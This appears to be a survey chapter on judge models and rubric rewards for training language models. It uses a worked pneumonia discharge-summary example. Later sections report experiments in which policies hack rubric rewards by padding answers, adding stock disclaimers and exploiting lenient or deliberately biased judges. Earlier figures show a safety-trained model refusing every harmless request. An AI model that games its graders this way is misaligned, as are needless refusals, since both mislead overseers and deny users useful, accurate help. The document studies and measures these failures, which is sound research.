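A judge model needs no preference data. The designer prompts it to score the output, and can replace it whenever a better model appears. In the *SumOne* experiment, training a summariser on such ratings worked less well than training it with the reconstruction reward on all three of the agent's tasks.

Judges of open-ended work are easiest to assess on tasks where nothing can be looked up. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher had rated higher. In each of the 92 pairs, the researcher was confident in both ratings and had placed the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale of overall quality. Other researchers' ratings matched this ordering an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60 per cent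 at its highest reasoning effort and 48 per cent at low effort. Guessing on 92 pairs will usually give a score between about 40 and 60 per cent, so Fable 5's best score was only narrowly above the range expected from chance, and every other model scored within it.

Those runs included the researchers' scoring guide, and most models did worse without it. When Fable 5 rated one proposal at a time, as a judge used in training often would, its ratings ordered the pair correctly 58 per cent of the time. Swapping the order of a pair changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although the guide told them not to.

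These figures should not be applied directly to summaries, because a judge can compare a summary with its source. They are more relevant to emphasis and clinical appropriateness, where a judge has to weigh what matters. A judge that is right 60 per cent of the time would still push a policy in the right direction on average if its mistakes were random, like the reversed labels in Aouad and colleagues' experiments. But training would amplify a consistent preference for direct or long answers, because that kind of error does not average out.

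Human ratings of such work are not a firm standard either. In *TASTE*, researchers' preferences matched one another's only 53 per cent of the time before any discussion. The figure was 68 per cent after pairs of researchers had discussed their disagreements and only the confident ratings were kept. Going by the time Baig and colleagues allotted for rating and discussion, the 92 pairs took about 90 hours of researchers' work, or roughly an hour for each usable comparison.

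## Training experiments with rubrics

A judge model that is unreliable at rating whole texts may still be able to answer narrower questions, such as whether a discharge summary gives the dose of a new medicine. Rubrics break quality down into such questions. In the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), Chen, Han and colleagues distinguish analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions on graded scales, from atomic rubrics, in which each criterion is a statement that is true or false of the output.

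### From criteria to a number

In the atomic rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, criterion j has a weight wⱼ. A judge model reads the output and returns cⱼ, which is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The reward is:

r = (sum of all wⱼ × cⱼ) ÷ (sum of all wⱼ)

A rubric with a single criterion that a program can check is an ordinary verifiable reward. Criteria with negative weights need a different denominator, because including those weights would push a perfect output's score above 1. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) divides by the sum of the positive weights only, then sets any negative result to 0.

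Suppose a patient is going home after pneumonia. Her doctors have started an antibiotic and stopped her ibuprofen because it was harming her kidneys, and they want another chest X-ray in six weeks. A policy writes two discharge summaries.

| Criterion | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names pneumonia as the reason for admission | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the antibiotic's dose and end date | 5 | Yes | Yes |
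| Asks for a chest X-ray in six weeks | 4 | No | Yes |
| Uses the hospital's usual headings | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells the patient to continue ibuprofen | −5 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 11/15 = 0.73 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

GRPO would reinforce Summary A, which omits the X-ray, over Summary B, which recommends a harmful drug. If the last weight were −3, B would score 0.80 and GRPO would reinforce the harmful advice instead.

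Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights by wording such criteria, which they call pitfalls, as things the output should avoid. If "does not tell the patient to continue ibuprofen" had a weight of +5, A would score 0.80, B 0.75 and a blank page 0.25. Under GRPO the two methods usually have the same effect, because their rewards differ only by a shift and a change of scale, and the advantage formula removes both. The exception is when negative weights give a summary a negative total. For example, a summary that meets only the headings criterion and recommends ibuprofen has a total of −4, which becomes 0, the same reward as a blank page.

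The wording of a rubric item must also match the sign of its weight. One pitfall item in a rubric that Gunjal and colleagues published has a weight of −1 and begins "Does not mention the risks" of correcting a patient's blood acidity too quickly. Their summed reward gives every pitfall item a weight of +0.9, on the assumption that the item describes good behaviour. For this item, that would reward the policy for leaving out the warning.

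### Letting the judge weigh the criteria

The designer can also show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one rating from 1 to 10, instead of summing separate marks. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and they call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. A judge that sees all the criteria at once can treat the ibuprofen advice as disqualifying, or detect that two criteria cover the same fact. But it is harder to trace why an output received a low rating, and a group of 16 outputs can receive at most ten different rewards.

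A gate makes some failures disqualifying without leaving that decision to the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) label each criterion essential or additional, and set the reward to 0 if the output fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. If avoiding the ibuprofen advice were essential, Summary B would score 0, whereas under a weighted sum it could make up for the error by meeting minor criteria. But a group in which every output fails an essential criterion provides no training signal.

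Yu and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about images. Its average score across 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than those of models trained on verifiable rewards alone. Their method also uses programs to check individual criteria where possible, so the gain cannot be attributed to the gate alone.

### Rules for refusing and complying

OpenAI had already used a similar reward to teach a chatbot when and how to refuse requests. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, turned a written policy on refusals into propositions such as "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language". A grader model estimated the probability that each proposition was true of a response. These probabilities, together with the probabilities of broader classes such as "ideal" and "disallowed", gave about 20 features φᵢ. The reward was:

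total reward = score from a helpfulness reward model + sum of all wᵢ × φᵢ

The researchers fitted the weights to rankings. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model generated four responses with specified virtues and faults, and the written policy determined their order. For a pair in which response a ranks above response b, the loss is:

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of b − total reward of a)

If a polite refusal scores 3.0 and a judgmental one scores 2.6, the loss is 0.6. The loss falls to 0 once the polite refusal scores at least 1 point higher. People labelled only 518 responses, and the researchers used them to improve the grader's instructions. The largest grader judged 94 per cent of propositions correctly and the smallest 44 per cent.

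In a blinded evaluation by members of the research team, the resulting model avoided unsafe content in 97.3 per cent of responses and avoided refusing 97.0 per cent of harmless requests. A model trained on human safety ratings scored 100 and 84.7 per cent on the same measures. An earlier version of the model trained on human ratings had refused every harmless request in the test set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in its preference data included a refusal as a bad example, so its reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. An explicit rule against needless refusals does not depend on the mix of examples in this way.

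Mu and colleagues also tried hand-set weights, ranging from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content, and the same weights multiplied by ten. On a combined measure of safety and willingness to help, the fitted weights scored 94.1 and the two hand-set versions scored 93.1 and 92.9, with standard errors of almost a point. The hand-set weights generally led to more needless refusals but could make the model safer, so fitting mainly changed the balance between the two aims.

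Those scores came from an automatic evaluation that reused the propositions from training, though with new prompts and without the fitted weights. The blinded human evaluation is better evidence. Mu and colleagues expected rules to work less well for subjective tasks such as writing a good essay. They suggested using rules for clear requirements and a preference-based reward for qualities such as coherence, both of which reports and summaries need.

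### HealthBench and agreement between physicians

Medical rubrics became available on a large scale in 2025 with HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by physicians. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, while 34 "consensus criteria" apply to many. The original grader for responses is GPT-4.1.

Several later papers used macro-F1 to measure agreement on whether a response meets a criterion. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Perfect agreement gives 1, and tossing a coin gives at most 0.5.

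*MeditronFO* (2026) covers all 29,511 judgements in HealthBench's validation set, each labelled by two to five physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) covers a sample of 3,000. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the benchmark for Japan, covers a smaller overlapping set in English and a new set in Japanese.

| Source | Judgements | Physicians with one another | Grader with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
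| *MeditronFO* | 29,511 | 0.672 | 0.698 (Gemma-4-31B) |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | 3,000 | – | 0.707 (GPT-4.1) |
| *JHealthBench-L*, English | 412 | 0.728 | 0.667 to 0.674 |
| *JHealthBench-L*, Japanese | 911 | 0.756 | – |

Graders therefore agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. But physicians often disagree even about a single written criterion, so a rubric makes the question more specific without eliminating disagreement.

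The English figures also cover only the consensus criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI-generated search overviews, and 85 per cent of the criteria it applied were each specific to a single conversation. On criteria of that kind, *MeditronFO* found that Gemma-4-31B graded more leniently than GPT-4.1, so it compared models only under the same grader.

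### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested whether rubrics written by a model could replace those written by physicians. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. Given the reference answers, GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics. Rubrics had an average of 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. In the summed reward, these labels had weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

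The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote 16 answers to each question and trained with GRPO for 300 steps. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Other runs used three simpler rewards:

- a rating from 1 to 10 with no further guidance
- a rating from 1 to 10 by comparison with the reference answer
- four generic criteria, the same for every question, such as being correct and concise

The rubric reward with one overall rating did best. It scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the unguided rating on HealthBench, and 7 per cent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It also did slightly better than the comparison with a reference answer. The generic criteria did worse than the question-specific ones because, according to Gunjal and colleagues, a fixed list misses some requirements and common mistakes.

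GPT-4o-mini also marked the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain may come from learning what this judge accepts. GPQA-Diamond has known answers, so its smaller gain depends less on the judge, but choosing the right option is weak evidence that a model can write a complete, well-organised long answer.

A further experiment trained on conversations from HealthBench itself and tested on 1,000 others.

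| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Unguided rating | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9 |

Giving the judge a reference answer accounted for most of the gain over the unguided rating. A rubric written without a reference answer did about equally well. Gunjal and colleagues say that this rubric significantly surpasses the reference-based rating, but a difference of 0.3 points does not support that. Deriving the rubric from a reference answer added about four points. The physicians' rubrics did no better, even though physicians had also written the test criteria.

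The importance labels had little effect. In another set of runs, models trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2 per cent, as did those trained with rubrics without pitfalls. Removing the importance labels gave 38.8, and keeping only the essential criteria gave 34.9. The same recipe seems to have produced both the 37.2 here and the 35.9 in the table, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. For this benchmark, having more criteria probably mattered more than weighting them.

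Rubrics helped most when the judge was small, although the pattern was uneven.

| Judge during training | Score with rubric (%) | Score with unguided rating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 26.7 | 22.0 |

In a separate test, the judges compared about 3,000 clinician-approved answers with versions that a model had deliberately made worse. Rubrics helped every judge pick the better answer, and again helped small judges most. A checklist may make it easier to detect deliberate damage, such as a missing safety warning, than differences between several answers from one policy.

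### Checklists for ordinary instructions

Several papers proposed rubric rewards for open-ended tasks in the summer of 2025, including *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) built checklists for 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. They had small models answer each request to show what could go wrong, then asked a 72-billion-parameter model to list the possible failures as yes-or-no questions and rate the importance of each from 0 to 100.

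The judge scored each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as the presence of a keyword, they averaged the program's result with the judge's score. If the keyword was missing but the judge gave 80, the item scored 40. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, used only the program's result.

The researchers compared pairs of responses by their weighted averages, kept the 40 per cent of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and trained with DPO. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on IFEval, which tests formatting instructions, and InFoBench, which measures the share of a request's requirements that a response meets.

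| Source of preferences | IFEval average | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Reward model Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| Reward model ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

The second row is the most useful comparison because it uses the same judge and the same number of ratings. Adding the checklist raised the InFoBench score by eight points. The checklist's advantage over the reward models on InFoBench was much smaller. On AlpacaEval, which compares general answers with those of another model, training on Skywork's preferences beat the checklist by a large margin. InFoBench also resembles the training reward, since both count satisfied requirements. In early runs, the policy sometimes described the response instead of writing it, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response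 address the request directly.

### Criteria from a patient's later record

Nagar and colleagues derived their criteria from what later happened to each patient. They cut hospital stays in MIMIC-IV at a random point and gave the policy only the record up to then. A language model with access to the whole stay wrote a question about the next decision, an answer supported by later events, and a rubric with weights from −10 to +10. The policy never saw the rubric. The researchers excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, so that the later care would be a reasonable standard.

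This reduces dependence on one writer's wording but not on one team's decisions. A patient can recover despite an unnecessary test, and another team might have chosen an equally good treatment.

On new patients, under the same scoring rule as in training, the starting model scored 75.3 per cent. GRPO raised this to 78.0, and merging the trained model with the starting model raised it to 84.9. GPT-5 scored 77.8. The final model's answers averaged 8,300 characters, against 3,000 for GPT-5, and its largest advantage was in completeness (80.9 against 59.6 per cent). Dividing by positive weights encourages long answers, because each extra item may satisfy a criterion and lowers the score only if another criterion penalises it.

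Results outside this scoring system were more mixed. HealthBench scores rose from 0.364 to 0.415. In blinded comparisons, two orthopaedic surgeons preferred the model to GPT-5 in 86 per cent of cases, but two family doctors preferred it in only 48 per cent. One surgeon called missing something "medical negligence", whereas the family doctors wanted the answer first and fewer tests. The four clinicians considered 89 per cent of the model-written criteria relevant. The judge's marks matched theirs 77 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.42, usually considered moderate agreement.

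### Rating scales and safety flags

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to conduct consultations with simulated patients and write the clinical notes afterwards. A judge model rated each consultation on 26 scales in six groups, mostly from 1 to 5. Management of the illness received 3/9 of the weight, diagnosis 2/9, and communication, documentation, history-taking and style 1/9 each. The weighted total ranged from 0 to 3.

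Safety flags then reduced the reward by 2 points for inventing clinical information and by 3 for recommending a harmful action, enough to cancel even a perfect score. By comparison, a one-point rise on the diagnosis scale added 0.17. Total penalties were capped at 3, so if a consultation contained a harmful recommendation, invented facts did not lower the reward further.

Nine scales shared the 1/9 weight for documentation. If they counted equally, a one-point rise on one of them, such as accuracy or conciseness, added 0.009 to the reward. Documentation scores reached their ceiling almost immediately, so they differed little between responses and gave GRPO little to learn from. History-taking scores, by contrast, improved steeply.

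On new cases scored the same way, average ratings for overall management rose from 3.98 to 4.52. Liévin and colleagues say this mainly confirms that the model learned to optimise its training signal, and they rely more on other tests. One of these, a benchmark of repeated visits, used the same judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It showed clear gains in five of six categories and no reliable change in the sixth, diagnosis and management. The most independent evidence came from clinicians, who preferred the trained model in 87.6 per cent of 97 blinded comparisons. They judged the whole system, so their preference does not show whether the weights were well chosen.

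### Weights set in advance

Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026), in *MedUPS*, trained models to predict the next step in published case reports of uncommon illnesses. A judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on four criteria:

R = (3 × correct + specific + 2 × grounded + complete) ÷ 14

An answer that names the wrong test can still score 0.43 if it has the right level of detail and contains no invented information. The researchers chose the weights in advance to favour correctness and grounding in the record. They did not test other weights and state that the effect of the weights is unknown.

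Training raised a 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 55.2 to 66.7 per cent, as scored by a judge from the same family as the training judge. The trained model's accuracy was 9.2 points lower when GPT-5.6 marked the same answers, a difference larger than its 5.8-point lead over the best untrained GPT-5.6 model. No clinician had labelled the answers, so the study does not show which judge was closer to clinical opinion.

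A model also sorted the trained policy's failures by cause. Among failures on questions about what to do next, it classed none as clear clinical errors and about three quarters as disagreements over which of several defensible steps should come first. Changing the weights of the rubric's criteria cannot correct this, because the correctness criterion accepts only the step in the report.

### Who chooses the weights

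The designs differ in who sets each criterion's weight and whether anyone checks it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct use of experts. The researchers, working at the investment company Vanguard, trained a model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained why one worked better than another. The researchers turned these explanations into four criteria, with weights obtained from the experts. Before training, they checked the judge's scores against expert labels that the judge had not seen.

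| Design | Who set the weights | Check on the weights or rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | A fitting procedure, from rankings based on a written policy | Comparison with hand-set weights |
| Gunjal and colleagues | A model chose the labels, researchers the numbers | A run without importance labels |
| Nagar and colleagues | A language model | Clinicians reviewed and reordered the criteria |
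| Liévin and colleagues | Researchers, who put management and diagnosis first | Clinicians compared the final models |
| Ben Shoham and colleagues | Researchers, in advance | None |
| Bansal and colleagues | Subject experts | Expert labels, before training |

Fitted weights are not necessarily more objective than chosen ones. Before a program can fit weights for discharge summaries, somebody has to rank Summary A, which omits the X-ray, against Summary B, which recommends ibuprofen. Ranking whole summaries may be easier for a clinician than deciding whether a fault deserves −3 or −5, but it involves the same judgement. The rankings also have to come from the people who will use the summaries. The surgeons and family doctors in Nagar and colleagues' study wanted different amounts of detail, so a rubric fitted to one group's rankings could train a policy that the other group likes less.

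## Experiments that measure how rubric rewards are exploited

The trained policy's accuracy dropped by 9.2 points when a second model re-marked the answers in the *MedUPS* experiment. A rubric score can overstate quality because the judge credits criteria that the answer does not meet, or because the rubric, even when applied correctly, leaves out something that readers need. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two faults separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

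### One judge for training, three for evaluation

The researchers used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical or science questions. Each question came with a model-written rubric from the RubricHub collection, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. For each subject, they did two runs that differed only in the judge. One used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

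A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. The three models come from different developers, but OpenAI made both GPT-5.4 and the two training judges. On answers from the untrained policy, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92 per cent of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83 per cent in medicine and 76 per cent in science. Most of the weak judge's errors gave undeserved credit. In science, it wrongly accepted 19.8 per cent of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4 per cent.

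### The exploitation rate

A rising reward usually mixes real improvement with undeserved credit. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what the policy had just learned. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but did not at the previous checkpoint. The credit counts as incorrect if all three panel members reject it. Then:

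exploitation rate = weight of incorrect new credits ÷ weight of all new credits

The rubric for the pneumonia patient's discharge summary can serve as an example.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel members who accept it at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names pneumonia as the reason for admission | 5 | Met | Met | 3 |
| Gives the antibiotic's dose and end date | 5 | Not met | Met | 0 |
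| Asks for a chest X-ray in six weeks | 4 | Not met | Met | 3 |
| Uses the hospital's usual headings | 1 | Not met | Met | 1 |

The first criterion is excluded because its credit is not new. The other three have a total weight of 10, and the panel unanimously rejects only the antibiotic criterion, which has a weight of 5, so the rate is 50 per cent. If one panel member had accepted it, the rate would have been zero. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore call their figures lower bounds, which is correct as long as the panel's unanimous rejections are right.

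| Run | First checkpoint interval | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | 39% | Rose to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 63% | Rose to 75% |
| Medical, strong judge | 15–21% | No upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28% | No upward trend |

These rates are much higher than the judges' ordinary error rates. This is probably because a criterion that the answers clearly meet stays credited from one checkpoint to the next and drops out of the calculation, while one on which the judge's verdicts vary can enter it repeatedly. The rate can also rise because the policy has less left to learn. If a policy gains 30 points of deserved credit and 20 of undeserved credit in one interval, and 10 and 20 in a later one, the rate rises from 40 to 67 per cent even though the policy gains the same amount of undeserved credit in both.

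The weak-judge runs also went wrong by other measures. In the medical run, the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. The HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The paper describes this as losing a quarter of the gain, but by its own figures the loss is about a fifth. Under the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. By this measure, even the policy trained with the weak judge ended better than it started. The main problem was that later training made it worse while the training reward suggested it was improving.

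The larger medical policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, earned more reward from the panel, but their exploitation rate under the weak judge again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper decline with a newer 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training again used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and RubricHub rubrics, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the answers to separate test questions. On difficult HealthBench questions, the score given by Claude peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the score given by GPT-4o-mini rose to 72 per cent. On science questions, the score given by Claude fell from 67.5 to about 46 per cent by step 600. Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's errors favoured the policy, and it rejected at most 3.1 per cent of the criteria that Claude accepted.

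A judge that was too strict by a constant amount could not produce this pattern, because it would lower the curve without changing its shape. Some of the fall in the science result may come from unfinished answers, because every answer late in training ran to the length limit. These late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 incorrect credits from their four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the training judge was wrong, without mentioning the medical or scientific content. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into three groups of similar size. The examples here apply these groups to the discharge summary.

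- **Partly met criteria (36.0 per cent).** The criterion asks for the antibiotic's dose and end date. The summary gives only the dose, and the judge accepts it.
- **Content inferred but never stated (34.6 per cent).** The criterion asks the summary to say that the patient's doctors stopped her ibuprofen. The summary lists her current medicines, ibuprofen is not among them, and the judge fills in the rest.
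- **Loose matching (29.4 per cent).** The criterion asks for a chest X-ray in six weeks. The summary recommends "appropriate follow-up", which is on the same topic, and the judge treats it as equivalent.

In each case the policy earns a criterion's full weight without fully meeting it. A vague sentence about follow-up may earn credit on several criteria, and it is easier to write than the correct interval for each test. But a reader of the discharge summary needs the end date and the six-week interval.

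The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of grading with rubrics. They may be right, but one model described all the failures and another sorted them into a fixed list of types, which could make different judges look more alike than they are.

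### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Asking three expensive models to mark every criterion at every checkpoint is often impractical. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised the self-internalisation gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, they show the policy the question together with its rubric and have it write ten answers. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric in view and without it:

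gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is e^(−0.3), or 0.74, times as probable without the rubric as with it. The gap moves towards zero as training teaches the policy to write without the rubric what it would have written with the rubric in its prompt.

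Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judges, the gap came closest to zero in mid-training, then levelled off or widened again. In every run, the best checkpoint as measured by the gap was within 100 steps of the best as measured by the panel's reward. The weak judges' reward was highest at or near the end of training, so it could not be used to decide when to stop earlier. Answer length does not seem to explain how the gap changed, because answers grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing.

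Stopping training at the right time had a modest benefit. Across the three model sizes, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward out of 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when relying on the training judge. Showing the model the rubric made a much larger difference. With the medical rubrics in its prompt, the untrained policy received a panel reward of 0.75, about twice what any amount of weak-judge training achieved without them. A hospital that knows its criteria in advance might get better results by putting them in the prompt.

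The gap is also measured against the rubric, so it cannot reveal a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end, but by then judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Better by the rubric, worse to other judges

The three panel models compared answers from the untrained policy and the final trained policy on 500 medical questions. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 per cent when they did not. Because the same models reached opposite conclusions, a more accurate judge would not have removed the conflict.

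Mahmoud and colleagues also had the judges rate several qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric, and repeated the exercise on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Medical questions, before | After | HealthBench questions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
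| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The losses were smaller on HealthBench, where the overall rating barely changed. The trained policy also lost in the other runs. It came closest to parity in science with the strong judge, where it won 37.6 per cent of comparisons made without a rubric. The strong judge reduced the decline in GPT-5.4's overall rating from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

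The instructions given to the judges without a rubric influenced this result. The prompt defined the rated qualities, asked for special attention to factual accuracy, and said that a long answer with several errors should score below a short accurate one. The accuracy scale also counted errors without adjusting for length. One or two errors meant a 5 and three or four meant a 3, so the fall from 4.85 to 4.00 corresponds to roughly one more error per answer. Because the answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, the trained policy may have been no less accurate per sentence. An extra false statement is still worse for a patient, but the size of the overall preference depends on how much a reader minds length. The surgeons and family doctors who judged the clinical model of Nagar and colleagues disagreed about how much length mattered.

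### Why a rubric rewards additions

Mahmoud and colleagues then had a model classify the 12,956 criteria for the 500 medical questions. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Those that require correctness or the absence of something undesirable carried 8.6 per cent, and criteria that fitted neither group carried the rest.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight (%) | Met before (%) | Met after (%) |
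|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| A list of items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Clear style or a given format | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Absence of something undesirable | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| Verified correctness | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |

Safety disclaimers improved most. They are probably the easiest item to add, because one stock sentence advising the reader to see a doctor suits almost any medical question. The judges' separate safety ratings did not improve.

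The imbalance arises because a doctor can list the few facts that the pneumonia patient's discharge summary must contain before seeing any output, but cannot list everything the summary might get wrong. It could list an allergy the patient doesn't have, name the wrong kidney, report a scan that never took place, or bury the important instruction under two pages of general advice. Each error would need its own criterion, and most of those criteria would never apply.

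A general criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" covers them all, but it requires the judge to verify every statement instead of searching for one. It is also either met or not, so errors after the first do not reduce the reward further. Suppose this criterion has a weight of 4, and the policy can add four doubtful statements, each with a 30 per cent chance of satisfying some other criterion with a weight of 5. The expected gain is 6 and the greatest possible loss is 4, or zero if the summary already contains an error. A radiology rubric that lists the findings in a reference report would give the policy the same incentive to mention more findings.

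This account fits the data, but the evidence for it is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each question's answers at eight checkpoints and found that answers which met more presence criteria were also longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was not correlated with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01). Comparing answers to the same question controls for differences in difficulty between questions but not for training time, and two quantities that both rise during a run will be correlated even if neither causes the other. No run changed the balance of criteria while holding everything else fixed. HealthBench gives correctness and absence more weight (22.5 per cent), and losses on it were smaller, but the policy was tested on HealthBench, not trained on it, so this does not show what training on a more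 balanced rubric would do.

The effect of an imperfect rubric also depends on how strongly answers are optimised against it. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a model wrote five answers to each of 18 difficult tasks without seeing a rubric, and a judge then picked the best one using a model-written rubric. In 27.8 per cent of cases, the picked answer broke a condition that the benchmark could check, compared with 44.4 per cent for a random choice. The imperfect rubric helped here, but picking one of five answers is very mild optimisation compared with hundreds of training steps.

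### Planting a known bias in the judge

In ordinary training, several biases in the judge act at once and nobody knows when the policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a test environment, CHERRL, in which they add the bias themselves. One judge scores the answer against its rubric. A second looks only for a chosen feature and returns 1 if it is there and 0 if not:

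training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × feature score

Wang and colleagues planted four features in training: certain words, a type of friendly closing phrase, praise of the answer within the answer, and a rigid three-part format. They tested each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of prompts with detailed instructions, in eight training runs with a 4-billion-parameter model.

They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which two smoothed measures passed their thresholds: the average gap between the training reward and the rubric score, and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. The gap is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means that 20 per cent of answers earn it. The onset therefore marks when the feature becomes common, which need not be when quality begins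 to fall, since a good answer with a friendly closing phrase also counts towards it.

Six of the eight runs reached an onset, after which the rubric score levelled off or fell while the training reward kept rising.

| Run | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range over thresholds | Best detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, friendly closing | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
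| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. If 20 per cent of good answers had it and 10 per cent of the others did, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio 2.25. On both datasets, onset came later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary learning spreads a feature that often accompanies good answers, while a feature that accompanies poor answers has to overcome the lower rubric score. But there were only six runs, and repeats with a smaller and a larger bonus did not add support for this pattern. The repeats covered only the favoured words on HealthBench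 and the three-part format on VerInstruct, and at each bonus size the format had the higher ratio but the later onset.

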